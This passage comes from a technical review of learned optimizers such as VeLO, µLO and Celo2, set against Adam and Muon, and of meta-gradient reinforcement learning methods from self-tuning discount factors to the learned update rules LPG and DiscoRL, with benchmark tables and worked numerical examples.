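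Adam's contribution is clearest in the work of Choi and colleagues. When their learned optimizer updated every weight of BERT-Tiny, a small language model, the final validation loss was 3.889, compared with 3.815 for Adam at its default settings. The loss fell to 3.463 when Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer and the learned optimizer updated the rest.

The clearest test of the learned part compares Celo2 with Muon. Moudgil and colleagues set up the two so that the only difference was that Celo2 orthogonalized the MLP's output and Muon orthogonalized a running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 and 3.3564, a gap that a different random seed could easily reverse. The update rule learned from 8×8 images was therefore about as good as a simple average when both used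 the same hand-designed steps.

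## Whether learned optimizers work on larger models and longer runs

Meta-training needs thousands of training runs, so researchers do it on small models. A learned optimizer is useful only if it also works on tasks that are too big to include, which requires three kinds of transfer:

- **Larger models.** Layers may be wider or more numerous than any in meta-training, and an update that suits a narrow layer can be far too big for a wide one.
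- **Longer runs.** Small errors have more time to accumulate, and the model's weights reach values the optimizer has never met.
- **New kinds of task.** An optimizer that learned on image classifiers may have to train a language model.

An optimizer can manage one of these and fail at another.

### VeLO

Metz and colleagues hoped that VeLO would transfer because its meta-training covered so many tasks. They reported that it trained at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of their 83 small test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them. If speedups like these had carried over to other people's models, VeLO would eventually have saved more computation than its meta-training used.

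Learned optimizers did not carry over to large models. Thérien and colleagues point out that hand-designed optimizers beat the learned optimizer VeLO on the largest image and language models in VeLO's own paper, and Moudgil and colleagues put its limit at about 600 million parameters. VeLO also did poorly on runs longer than those it was meta-trained on, and in reinforcement learning the agents it trained stopped improving early.

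*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test of VeLO on four tasks from a standard benchmark. It compares VeLO with five hand-designed formulas at default settings. The table shows the training loss after a fixed number of steps.

| Task | VeLO | Adam | Best of the five formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.1229 | 0.1225 | 0.1220 |
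| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2804 | 0.2702 | 0.2692 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 0.0470 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0165 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on molecules. Its training loss was about 0.3% higher than Adam's on adverts, 4% higher on scans, and more than twice as high on ImageNet. It still had the lowest validation loss on ImageNet, so its worse fit to the training images did not hurt its results on held-out images.

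Rezk and colleagues also found that the planned number of steps given to VeLO needed tuning. When they gave it a number 25% lower, VeLO reached the target training loss on adverts in time, which it had failed to do with the full number. On molecules, the lower number made it miss the target. This undermines the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, although Adam with a decaying learning rate also requires choosing the length of the decay.

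### Keeping updates in proportion to width

µLO tackles the problem of wider models with mathematics instead of more meta-training tasks. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are about 1 in size and one training step changes every weight by 0.001, always in the direction that raises the output. With 128 inputs, the output rises by 0.128. With 8,192 inputs, it rises by 8.192, which would swamp an output that is normally about 1. An optimizer that learned a good step size on the narrow layer would therefore wreck the wide one.

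Dividing each update by n fixes this, because changes of 0.128/n raise the output by 0.128 at any width. This rule is part of the maximal update parametrization, or µP, which Greg Yang and others designed so that developers could tune a learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. µP also sets the size of the starting weights. These are random, so their contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of about 1/√n therefore keep the output near 1. Updates have to be divided by n rather than √n because training lines them up with the inputs, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

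Thérien and colleagues worked out the corresponding rules for the 2022 MLP and for VeLO's design, then meta-trained each with and without µP. The meta-training tasks were plain networks 128, 512 and 1,024 units wide, trained for 1,000 steps to classify small ImageNet pictures. Without µP, the learned MLP diverged on networks wider than 2,048 units, even on the same pictures. With µP, it kept lowering the loss on networks up to 8,192 units wide, the widest tested.

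They then ranked six optimizers by training loss on five kinds of task, including a language model and a vision transformer, which applies a language model's architecture to images. The table gives each optimizer's average rank after 5,000 steps, with 1 being the best. µAdam is Adam with the µP rules.

| Optimizer | Width 2,048 | Largest widths |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP with µP | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| VeLO design with µP | 2.4 | 2.0 |
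| µAdam | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Learned MLP without µP | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| VeLO design without µP | 6.0 | 5.8 |

AdamW does worse at the largest widths partly because of how it was tuned. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings for it on each task, but only at a width of 1,024, and its best learning rate changes with width. µAdam is the fairer comparison because its settings are meant to carry over to other widths. The learned MLP still ranked ahead of µAdam, though the ranks don't show by how much.

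µP also helped with depth and run length, which its theory does not cover. Both µP optimizers stayed stable on networks with 16 layers instead of 3 and on runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times longer than in meta-training. Thérien and colleagues suggest that this is because µP keeps the networks' internal values stable.

New kinds of task remained harder for µLO. In slides for their 2026 conference talk, Thérien and colleagues report that µLO beat the original VeLO on tasks like those µLO was meta-trained on, while VeLO did better on unfamiliar ones. VeLO's broad meta-training therefore seems to help with unfamiliar tasks in a way that µP does not.

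### Celo2 with a tuned learning rate

Celo2 was also meta-trained narrowly, on only four sets of tiny images, but it trained a much larger model than VeLO could. Moudgil and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 XL, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they describe as a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Training was stable and reached a lower loss than with AdamW or VeLO.

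Users of Celo2 still have to find the learning rate. Moudgil and colleagues generally tried seven rates and kept the best, and for language models they also tried three strengths of weight decay. Celo2's best rate fell from 0.000464 at 30 million parameters to 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, a 23-fold drop. AdamW's best rate fell even more, by a factor of about 100. So the direction of Celo2's updates transferred to the larger model, but their size had to be retuned. A developer who can afford only one full-size run would need a rule for predicting the rate, as with AdamW.

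In a test of longer runs, Celo2 and VeLO each trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in Celo2's meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO's meta-training had included ImageNet, vision transformers and runs of up to 200,000 steps. However, VeLO ran without tuning, while Celo2 used the best of seven learning rates, and finding that rate took more computation than the faster run saved. Every optimizer began to overfit at a test accuracy of about 66%, so lowering the training loss faster was of limited value.

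Reinforcement learning was the most unfamiliar task, with noisy gradients and data that changes with the agent's behaviour. Agents learned three Atari games (Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders). Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO's scores levelled off far lower. The agents' networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so this tested the optimizers on a new kind of task but not on larger models.

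Celo2 also stores more running averages than Adam, and orthogonalization makes each training step take about 1.3 times as long. At that overhead, Celo2 would need 23% fewer steps than Adam to finish at the same time.

### ELO compared with Muon

Muon is a harder baseline for learned optimizers than AdamW, which it usually beats. Huang and colleagues compared Muon with Celo2 meta-trained by ELO, their method for spending more of meta-training on the later parts of long runs. ELO-trained Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon on GPT-2 models with 30 and 124 million parameters. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Muon did best, followed by ELO-trained Celo2, which did much better than ordinary Celo2.

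The win at 124 million parameters may overstate ELO's performance, because Huang and colleagues chose one of its settings using that same task. The loss at 1.3 billion fits their conclusion that their learned optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest adding µP or a related parametrization that also covers depth.

They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table shows validation accuracy, averaged over three runs.

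| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| 2022 MLP | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| 2022 MLP with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO more than doubled the MLP's accuracy on the vision transformer without changing the images it learned from. This is good evidence that much of the earlier failure came from the meta-training procedure rather than the tiny tasks. Celo2 gained much less, perhaps because its built-in normalization and orthogonalization already prevented the worst errors.

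These accuracies depend on how strongly the training program distorted the images. Applying four random distortions to each image suited AdamW, but the learned optimizers overfitted with four and did best with six, which made AdamW worse. Huang and colleagues therefore tuned the distortions separately for each optimizer. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer who replaces AdamW with a learned optimizer would also have to retune the distortions. Huang and colleagues did not report results for Muon on images.

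### From 160 steps to 100,000

The optimizer that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026 had the largest increase in run length over meta-training. They meta-trained it on runs of 160 steps, and it then trained BERT-Tiny stably for 100,000 steps, 625 times as many. It probably stayed stable because every update is a limited mixture of gradients the model has already produced.

Stable training did not always produce a lower loss. When the learned optimizer updated every weight, its loss was higher than Adam's on both language models (4.299 compared with 4.268 on GPT-Tiny). Using Adam for only the embeddings and output layer lowered the loss to 4.250. On a vision transformer, the learned optimizer reached a final accuracy of 31.7%, compared with 28.0% for Adam and 31.2% for gradient descent with momentum. Across nine combinations of network and dataset for classifying graph nodes, its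 accuracy averaged 76.5%, compared with 73.8% for Adam.

Choi and colleagues ran all the hand-designed optimizers at default settings because they wanted to know how well their own optimizer works without tuning. The results are encouraging for that use, but they do not show that it beats a tuned Adam. The test models were also very small (the language models had two layers), and a training step on GPT-Tiny took 2.3 times as long with their optimizer as with Adam.

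### The moving baseline

Weak baselines have misled researchers about hand-designed optimizers too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for GPT-3 could make AdamW train a model with about 100 million parameters twice as fast. Researchers had claimed a twofold speedup over recipes like this one for many new optimizers.

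Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives thoroughly and measured each alternative's speedup as a ratio of training data. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, all treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup was 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved scores on other tests. Extrapolating the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They also found that some optimizers overtook others late in training, as the learning rate fell, so an early lead is a poor guide to the final ranking.

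The shrinking speedup soon turned out to be partly fixable. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduced Hyperball, which can be added to any optimizer. In networks with normalization layers, doubling a weight matrix has little effect on the output, so what matters is the matrix's direction. An update of a given size turns a small matrix further than a large one. Hyperball fixes the size of both:

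W ← R · N(W − αR · N(u))

Here u is the optimizer's proposed update, R is the starting size of the matrix W, and N rescales a matrix to size 1. The learning rate α directly controls how far the matrix turns. With α = 0.01, an update at right angles to W turns it by about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees, whatever the size of the layer.

With Hyperball, Muon kept a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW in a run with 8 billion parameters, though people chose the settings for both by hand. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of only 1.4 between networks of 4 and 512 layers, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon. Hyperball gives hand-designed optimizers some of the transfer across model sizes that µP gave learned ones. In principle, it could also be applied to Celo2.

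Other recent work also suggests that Muon's advantage can last as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes steady gains to carrying settings over properly between model sizes. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) gives reason for caution about a reported improvement to Muon's weight decay. About 90% of the gain vanished on small models once the ordinary version was tuned equally well, although the remaining gain grew with model size.

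Which optimizer wins can also depend on whether the comparison uses equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two vision transformers. Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language with equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of Muon's training time. The experiments were small and used a reference implementation, and Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced this overhead to under 10%. Celo2 performs the same orthogonalization as Muon, so overhead is a concern for it too.

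A lower loss at the end of pretraining may not lead to a better final model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with less data per parameter. The meta-training objective is the loss during or at the end of a run, so it doesn't measure performance after fine-tuning either. An optimizer for models that developers will fine-tune might need an outer loop that includes the fine-tuning.

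### What large developers use

No frontier laboratory has said publicly that it trains its main models with a learned optimizer. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hand-designed optimizers remain dominant in practice, and Moudgil and colleagues described the adoption of learned ones as limited. The companies with the strongest closed models seldom disclose their optimizers, so some may use learned ones privately.

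Among developers that disclose their optimizer, the new choice is Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with it. Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Kimi K2 came out in 2025, a year after a blog post introduced Muon, so caution about new optimizers cannot fully explain why laboratories have not adopted learned ones.

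The computation needed for meta-training is also no longer a good reason to avoid learned optimizers. If VeLO's meta-training took ten times the computation of GPT-3, an optimizer that saved 10% of every run would make up for it only after runs totalling 100 times GPT-3's computation. Celo2 and ELO need less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, so even a tiny saving on one large run would make up for it.

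Learned optimizers have not yet been shown to work at large scale. The largest language-model test of Celo2 with ELO used about 10 billion tokens, roughly 1/1,550 of Kimi K2's training data, and Muon performed best. Huang and colleagues consider large-scale meta-training crucial for broader transfer but lacked the resources to do it, and researchers have not yet combined it with the newer designs and ELO. VeLO shows that large-scale meta-training alone was not enough with an older design.

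## Reinforcement learning agents that tune their own settings

A learned optimizer changes how training uses the gradient of a loss, but people still choose the loss. That choice is harder in reinforcement learning, because the aim, such as a high score in a game, has no gradient that a program can compute directly. Developers therefore train on a substitute loss, which has its own settings. Since 2018, researchers have used meta-gradients to adjust those settings during training.

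In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, such as the points it just scored. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function estimates the average return from each state. An actor-critic agent uses neural networks to learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The actor makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted.

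### The discount factor and bootstrapping

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A small change in the discount factor γ can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait 100 steps for 3 points. With γ = 0.99, the 3 points are worth about 1.1 now, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.98, they are worth only about 0.4, so it should take the 1 point.

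A high γ can slow learning even when distant rewards matter, because those rewards depend on many later actions and chance events, which makes the return noisy. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) notes that many algorithms learn faster with a lower γ, especially early on, and that it can help to start with a low γ and raise it as the agent improves.

The bootstrapping parameter λ determines how much the agent relies on its own value estimates. The agent computes the return backwards from the end of a stretch of experience:

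G(t) = R(t+1) + γ[(1 − λ)v(t+1) + λG(t+1)]

Here v(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ = 0, the return is the next reward plus the discounted estimate, so it is steady but wrong if the critic is wrong. With λ = 1, the return uses the rewards the agent went on to receive, so it is accurate on average but varies from one attempt to the next.

### Differentiating through one update

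Xu and colleagues adjust γ and λ by updating the agent on one batch of experience and measuring the result on another. With θ for the agent's weights, η for the pair (γ, λ) and τ for the first batch, the update is

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

The outer loss J then evaluates θ′ on a second batch τ′, using fixed reference values η′ for the discount and bootstrapping. Only θ′ connects J to η, so the chain rule gives

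dJ/dη = ∂J(τ′, θ′, η′)/∂θ′ · ∂f/∂η

This leaves out the effect of η on earlier updates, so the horizon is one step, as in hypergradient descent. For the critic, f is α(G − v) · ∂v/∂θ, where α is the learning rate. The derivative of f with respect to η is α · ∂G/∂η · ∂v/∂θ.

Suppose θ is a single number, the critic's estimate for one state, and is currently 5. From that state, the agent receives 1 point and moves to a state with an estimated value of 10. It then receives 8 points and the game ends. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the return is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8) = 9.1. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.41.

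In a second game from the same state, the agent scores 11 points. With a reference discount of 1 and an outer loss of ½(11 − θ′)², the slope of the loss with respect to θ′ is −5.59. Raising γ would have moved θ′ at the rate 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and raising λ would have moved it at 0.1 × 0.9 × (8 − 10) = −0.18. The meta-gradient is therefore −5.03 for γ and 1.01 for λ. The outer loop raises γ and lowers λ, and both changes would have brought the estimate closer to 11.

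For the actor, the outer loss is low if the updated policy favours the actions in the second batch that led to higher returns than the critic predicted. The two batches can swap roles, so tuning needs no extra experience.

### The Atari result

Xu and colleagues added this method to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent from DeepMind, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The table gives the median score across the games, with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. Games began either at a point from a human's play or after a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. The discount in each column is the one the agent trained with, or the reference discount in the outer loss if the outer loop tuned γ.

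| Settings tuned | Human start, 0.99 | Human start, 0.995 | Idle start, 0.99 | Idle start, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Tuning γ helped in every comparison, while tuning λ alone made little difference. But the baseline was easy to improve by hand. Changing IMPALA's discount from 0.99 to 0.995 added more than 65 percentage points, and tuning both γ and λ by meta-gradient then added another 31 to 81.

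When γ changes, the critic's estimates become outdated because they predict returns under the old γ. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the actor and critic the current settings as an extra input. Without this input, the agent that tuned γ scored 183% from human starts, below the 211.9% that IMPALA scored without tuning.

### Tuning more of the objective

An actor-critic loss is a weighted sum of terms for the critic, the actor and the variety of the agent's actions. In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) tuned these weights as well as γ and λ. Their full agent, STACX, also learned from two additional losses with tunable settings. It raised the median Atari score from 243% to 364%, and scores generally rose as the outer loop tuned more settings. Lorraine and colleagues, by contrast, had gained little by tuning more than seven hyperparameters.

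The outer loop can also learn extra prediction tasks for the agent. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019), a second network computes quantities from later observations, and the agent learns to predict the discounted sum of each one. Learning these predictions trains layers that the policy also uses, and the meta-gradient changes what is predicted to improve play. The researchers tested the method on 10 games where a hand-designed extra task had helped most, and it gave large gains over IMPALA in 6 of them.

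*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRODO, a method that replaces the formula for the return with an LSTM. The LSTM takes rewards and value estimates as input and outputs the number that the critic should predict. In a simple game of catching a falling pellet, FRODO received only three steps of experience at a time, too few to see how most attempts ended. The agent still learned to play perfectly, so the LSTM must have learned some form of bootstrapping. On Atari, FRODO learned slowly at first but had overtaken IMPALA by the end of 16 billion frames.

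FRODO still relied on human design. Its outer loss was a standard actor-critic loss, with a penalty if successive LSTM outputs were inconsistent. Performance dropped significantly without the penalty, and it was also poor in all eight games tested when the network produced the whole loss instead of a target for the critic.

Researchers still use these methods. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies learned questions to a trading agent, and *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a coefficient in the policy update for agents that learn from recorded data.

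### The outer objective needs its own discount

The outer loss cannot use the γ that it is tuning. In a game where points are rare, setting γ to 0 would make the return almost always zero, so a critic that always predicted zero would have almost no error. This is the same problem as choosing the strength of a regularisation penalty to minimise the training loss.

People therefore choose the reference discount. Xu and colleagues found 0.995 by tuning IMPALA by hand, and Zahavy and colleagues reused that value for Atari but chose 0.99 for simulated robots. When Zahavy and colleagues varied the discount in five games, STACX beat IMPALA in 72% of the comparisons, which suggests that the exact value matters less once the outer loop tunes the other settings. Lower discounts still hurt both agents in some games.

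Using two discounts can bias the outer loss. A batch usually ends before the game does, so the outer loss includes the critic's estimate of the rewards still to come, and the critic was trained with the tuned γ. With a reward of 1 at every step, for example, the value is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the reference discount is 0.99, a critic trained at 0.9 would give a tenth of the correct value. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) reports that this bias can favour short-sighted policies and, in a toy problem, make tuning fail catastrophically. The remedy is to give the critic a second output, trained with the reference discount.

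### Changing the settings changes the data

In supervised learning, the training examples don't depend on the model's weights, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so changing its settings changes its policy and therefore its later experience. For example, a setting that makes the agent try more actions may lower its score at first but lead it to a better strategy. An exact meta-gradient over several updates must include this effect through a term called the sampling correction.

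Most methods leave the correction out. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this omission on a problem where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The metaparameters were two learning rates, one for early training and one for late training. The outer loop found the best nearby settings with the correction but moved away from them without it, even when it differentiated through the whole run.

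The correction makes the meta-gradient much noisier. Every action in an early batch may have influenced every later reward, so the correction multiplies each reward by a sum over all those actions. A larger batch for the agent's updates, which would usually reduce noise, therefore makes the correction noisier. In the same problem, the variance of the full, corrected meta-gradient was several orders of magnitude higher than that of an uncorrected one-step estimate, partly because the one-step gradient was much smaller.

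Evolution strategies need no correction because they only compare the scores of different runs. But when Vuorio and colleagues used them to tune exploration in a small grid world, the agent improved quickly and then got worse. They concluded that every estimator they tried had severe drawbacks, but they tested only a few simple problems.

### How far ahead to look

Looking only one update ahead makes tuning short-sighted, as in supervised training, but looking further ahead adds noise. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in the game Snake, where the agent collects fruit while avoiding its own growing body. They tuned γ, λ and two loss weights. Scores are averages of three runs, and the highest possible is 143.

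| Updates ahead | Final score | Noise in the meta-gradient (1 step = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | |
| 1 | 85 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |

The decline after three steps probably comes from the noise. In a simpler problem, Bonnet and colleagues removed most of the noise by averaging 256 meta-gradients for every outer update, and longer horizons then gave better results. For Snake, they used a weighted average of the meta-gradients for one, two and three steps, with the most weight on the shortest. This combination scored 115 and had less than half the noise of the three-step version.

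The best horizon depends on the metaparameters. Veeriah and colleagues found that one or two steps were too few to learn useful questions in a grid world. Performance generally improved up to 25 steps but was worse at 50. They suspected that noise caused the decline.

### Bootstrapped meta-gradients

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to look further ahead without differentiating through more updates. Their method has four steps:

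1. Update the agent K times with the current settings η, which gives the weights θ(K).
2. Continue for another L − 1 updates with the same settings, then take one step on an ordinary loss with fixed settings. The resulting weights are the target.
3. Measure the distance between θ(K) and the target, for example by comparing the action probabilities of the two policies.
4. Treat the target as fixed and adjust η to reduce this distance, differentiating only through the first K updates.

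The outer loop thus looks for settings that would let the agent reach in K updates the point it would otherwise reach in K + L. In the earlier example, with loss θ² and a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves the weight from 1 to 0.8. With L = 1, the target is 0.64, which a single update would reach with a learning rate of 0.18. With L = 3, the target is 0.41, which would require a rate of 0.295. A more distant target therefore calls for a larger change in the learning rate, although the program still differentiates through only one update.

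The ordinary step at the end keeps the target tied to an objective that people chose. When Flennerhag and colleagues used the learned settings to produce the whole target, tuning sometimes broke down, because the outer loop then only trained the agent to move faster in the direction it was already heading.

On the 57 Atari games, the method raised STACX's median score from about 350% to about 610% after 200 million frames. About 45% of the gain came from computing the target's ordinary step with RMSProp, which rescales the gradient much as Adam does. About 25% came from comparing policies and value estimates instead of raw weights, and only about 30% came from the longer horizon. With L = 1 and the same data as STACX, the score was about 520%. The longer horizon also used additional stored experience to compute the target, so the rise from 520% to 610% did not come from exactly the same data.

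These gains are large, but redesigning the agent by hand had already produced larger ones. Zahavy and colleagues note that MuZero, a 2019 agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, scored 731% after the same number of frames. They add that such design changes could be combined with self-tuning.

Bootstrapping can also tune settings that do not appear in the loss. Some agents explore by taking a random action with probability ε. The value of ε affects which data the agent collects but not how it learns from them, so the usual meta-gradient cannot easily tune it. Flennerhag and colleagues instead adjusted ε to bring the agent's action probabilities closer to those of a target policy. In a grid world where the rewards changed periodically, this worked significantly better than the best fixed value of ε.

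## Learning a complete reinforcement learning rule

Self-tuning agents adjust parts of a loss that people designed. Even with FRODO, people decided that the agent should have a critic and how the actor should learn from it. An outer loop can learn those decisions too. It starts with a randomly initialized neural network that turns an agent's experience into an update, and uses meta-gradients to improve this network until agents trained with it do well. Researchers then freeze the network and use it as a general learning rule for new agents in new environments.

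### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh et al. (2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. To their knowledge, it was the first method to learn an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. In each state, an LPG agent outputs its policy and y, a list of 30 numbers that add up to 1 and have no assigned meaning.

After the agent has acted for 20 steps, an LSTM reads the record backwards, from the last step to the first. For each step it receives:

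- the reward, and whether the game ended
- the discount factor
- the probability that the policy gave to the action taken
- the list y for the current state and for the next one

It returns a number u and a target list ŷ. The agent's weights θ then move in the direction

u · ∇log π(a|s) − c · ∇D(y, ŷ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action taken, D measures how far y is from its target, and c sets the strength of the second term. The action becomes more likely if u is positive and less likely if u is negative. Suppose the agent chose between two equally likely actions, and its weights are the two scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. With u = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the chosen action's score rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1, so the action's probability rises from 50% to 55%.

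An ordinary actor-critic rule would set u to the return minus the critic's estimate. The LSTM could learn to do this, but the design doesn't require it to. Because the LSTM never receives the game's images or list of actions, the same rule can train agents for very different games.

The list y allows the rule to handle long delays. In one of the training environments, the agent's first action determines a reward that may come 50 steps later. The LSTM processes only 20 steps at a time, so the first 20 may contain no reward at all. It can still estimate how good the first action was if y at the end of those steps indicates what usually follows. This is called bootstrapping, and the LSTM has to learn it from scratch. Learning it is hard because y affects the policy only if the LSTM uses y to compute u, and using y helps only if y already contains useful information.

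#### Meta-training on toy environments

Oh and colleagues trained 960 agents in parallel on 15 kinds of toy environment. Most were small grids where agents collect objects, and the rest were chains of states with delayed rewards. After every five updates, the outer loop measured the agents' returns and backpropagated through those five updates to adjust the LSTM. An agent's lifetime lasted roughly 800 to 23,000 updates, so each backward pass covered only a small fraction of it. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jackson and others in which evolution often found better rules than meta-gradients did.

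Meta-training was very unstable without several hand-designed aids. These included penalties on large updates and on overconfident predictions, and a separate program that picked each environment's learning rate. Oh and colleagues also restarted any agent whose policy had become deterministic. Meta-training took about 24 hours on 16 cores of Google's TPU chips.

LPG beat A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, in most of the training environments, even though the outer loop used A2C to compute LPG's meta-gradient. A version of LPG that received an ordinary value function in place of y was easier to meta-train but performed much worse in the end.

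The predictions resembled a value function. In a grid world, some of the 30 numbers in y were large near rewards and spread to neighbouring states. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true values from y. At the discount factor used to produce y, 0.995, this worked almost as well as starting from a standard value function, and at lower discount factors it worked better, so y also contained information about nearer rewards.

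#### Transfer to Atari

Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on 57 Atari games, none of which were used in meta-training. The agents beat human players on 14 of them. Atari was a large step from the grids and chains of meta-training, although LPG still performed worse than A2C overall and sometimes learned slowly or settled on a poor strategy. Oh and colleagues also used two of the games to select the best version of the rule and its learning rate, so Atari had some influence on the rule being tested.

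Performance on Atari rose quickly as the team added toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards were especially helpful. They suggested that researchers might one day design sets of environments instead of algorithms.

### DiscoRL

Five years later, many of the same researchers tried this at a much larger scale. The result was DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe on Google DeepMind's project page. The researchers replaced the toy environments with full video games and the LSTM with a larger meta-network, which sets targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent's loss measures how far its outputs are from those targets. For example, if the policy gives two actions 50% each and the target is 70% and 30%, the update moves the policy towards the target.

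PyPI's *disco-torch*, a community version of the released rule, lists the outputs that an agent must have:

- a policy
- 600 numbers for the current state, with no preset meaning
- 600 numbers for each possible action, also with no preset meaning
- an estimate of each action's value
- a prediction of the policy one step after each action

People chose the meanings of the last two. A fixed, hand-designed loss trains the value estimates, and the meta-network receives quantities computed from them. In this respect, DiscoRL learns less from scratch than LPG, which had no value function.

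The meta-network has 754,778 weights and contains two LSTMs. One reads each stretch of experience backwards, as in LPG. The other runs once per update on averages over the batch and keeps its memory for the agent's lifetime. Its output scales the activity of the first LSTM, so the rule can change as the agent gains experience. The meta-network applies the same small set of weights to every action, so it can work with any number of actions.

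#### A population of agents

Meta-training runs hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all updated by the same meta-network. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so its updates are useless. After the agents have trained for a while, the outer loop estimates how well they perform and differentiates through their updates to find how the meta-network should change. It then averages these changes over the population, which favours changes that help in many environments. Agents restart with new weights after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work both early and late in an agent's training.

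With this many weights, evolution strategies would need about 750,000 perturbations for each meta-gradient. Oh and colleagues instead computed the meta-gradients by differentiation, and saved memory with checkpointing and MixFlow-MG. The project page doesn't compare this approach with evolution at this scale, so DiscoRL shows that meta-gradients can find a strong rule but not that they are the best way to find one.

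#### Disco57 and Disco103

Oh and colleagues produced two rules, each named after the number of environments used to discover it. ProcGen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | New environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
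| Disco103 | 57 Atari games, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

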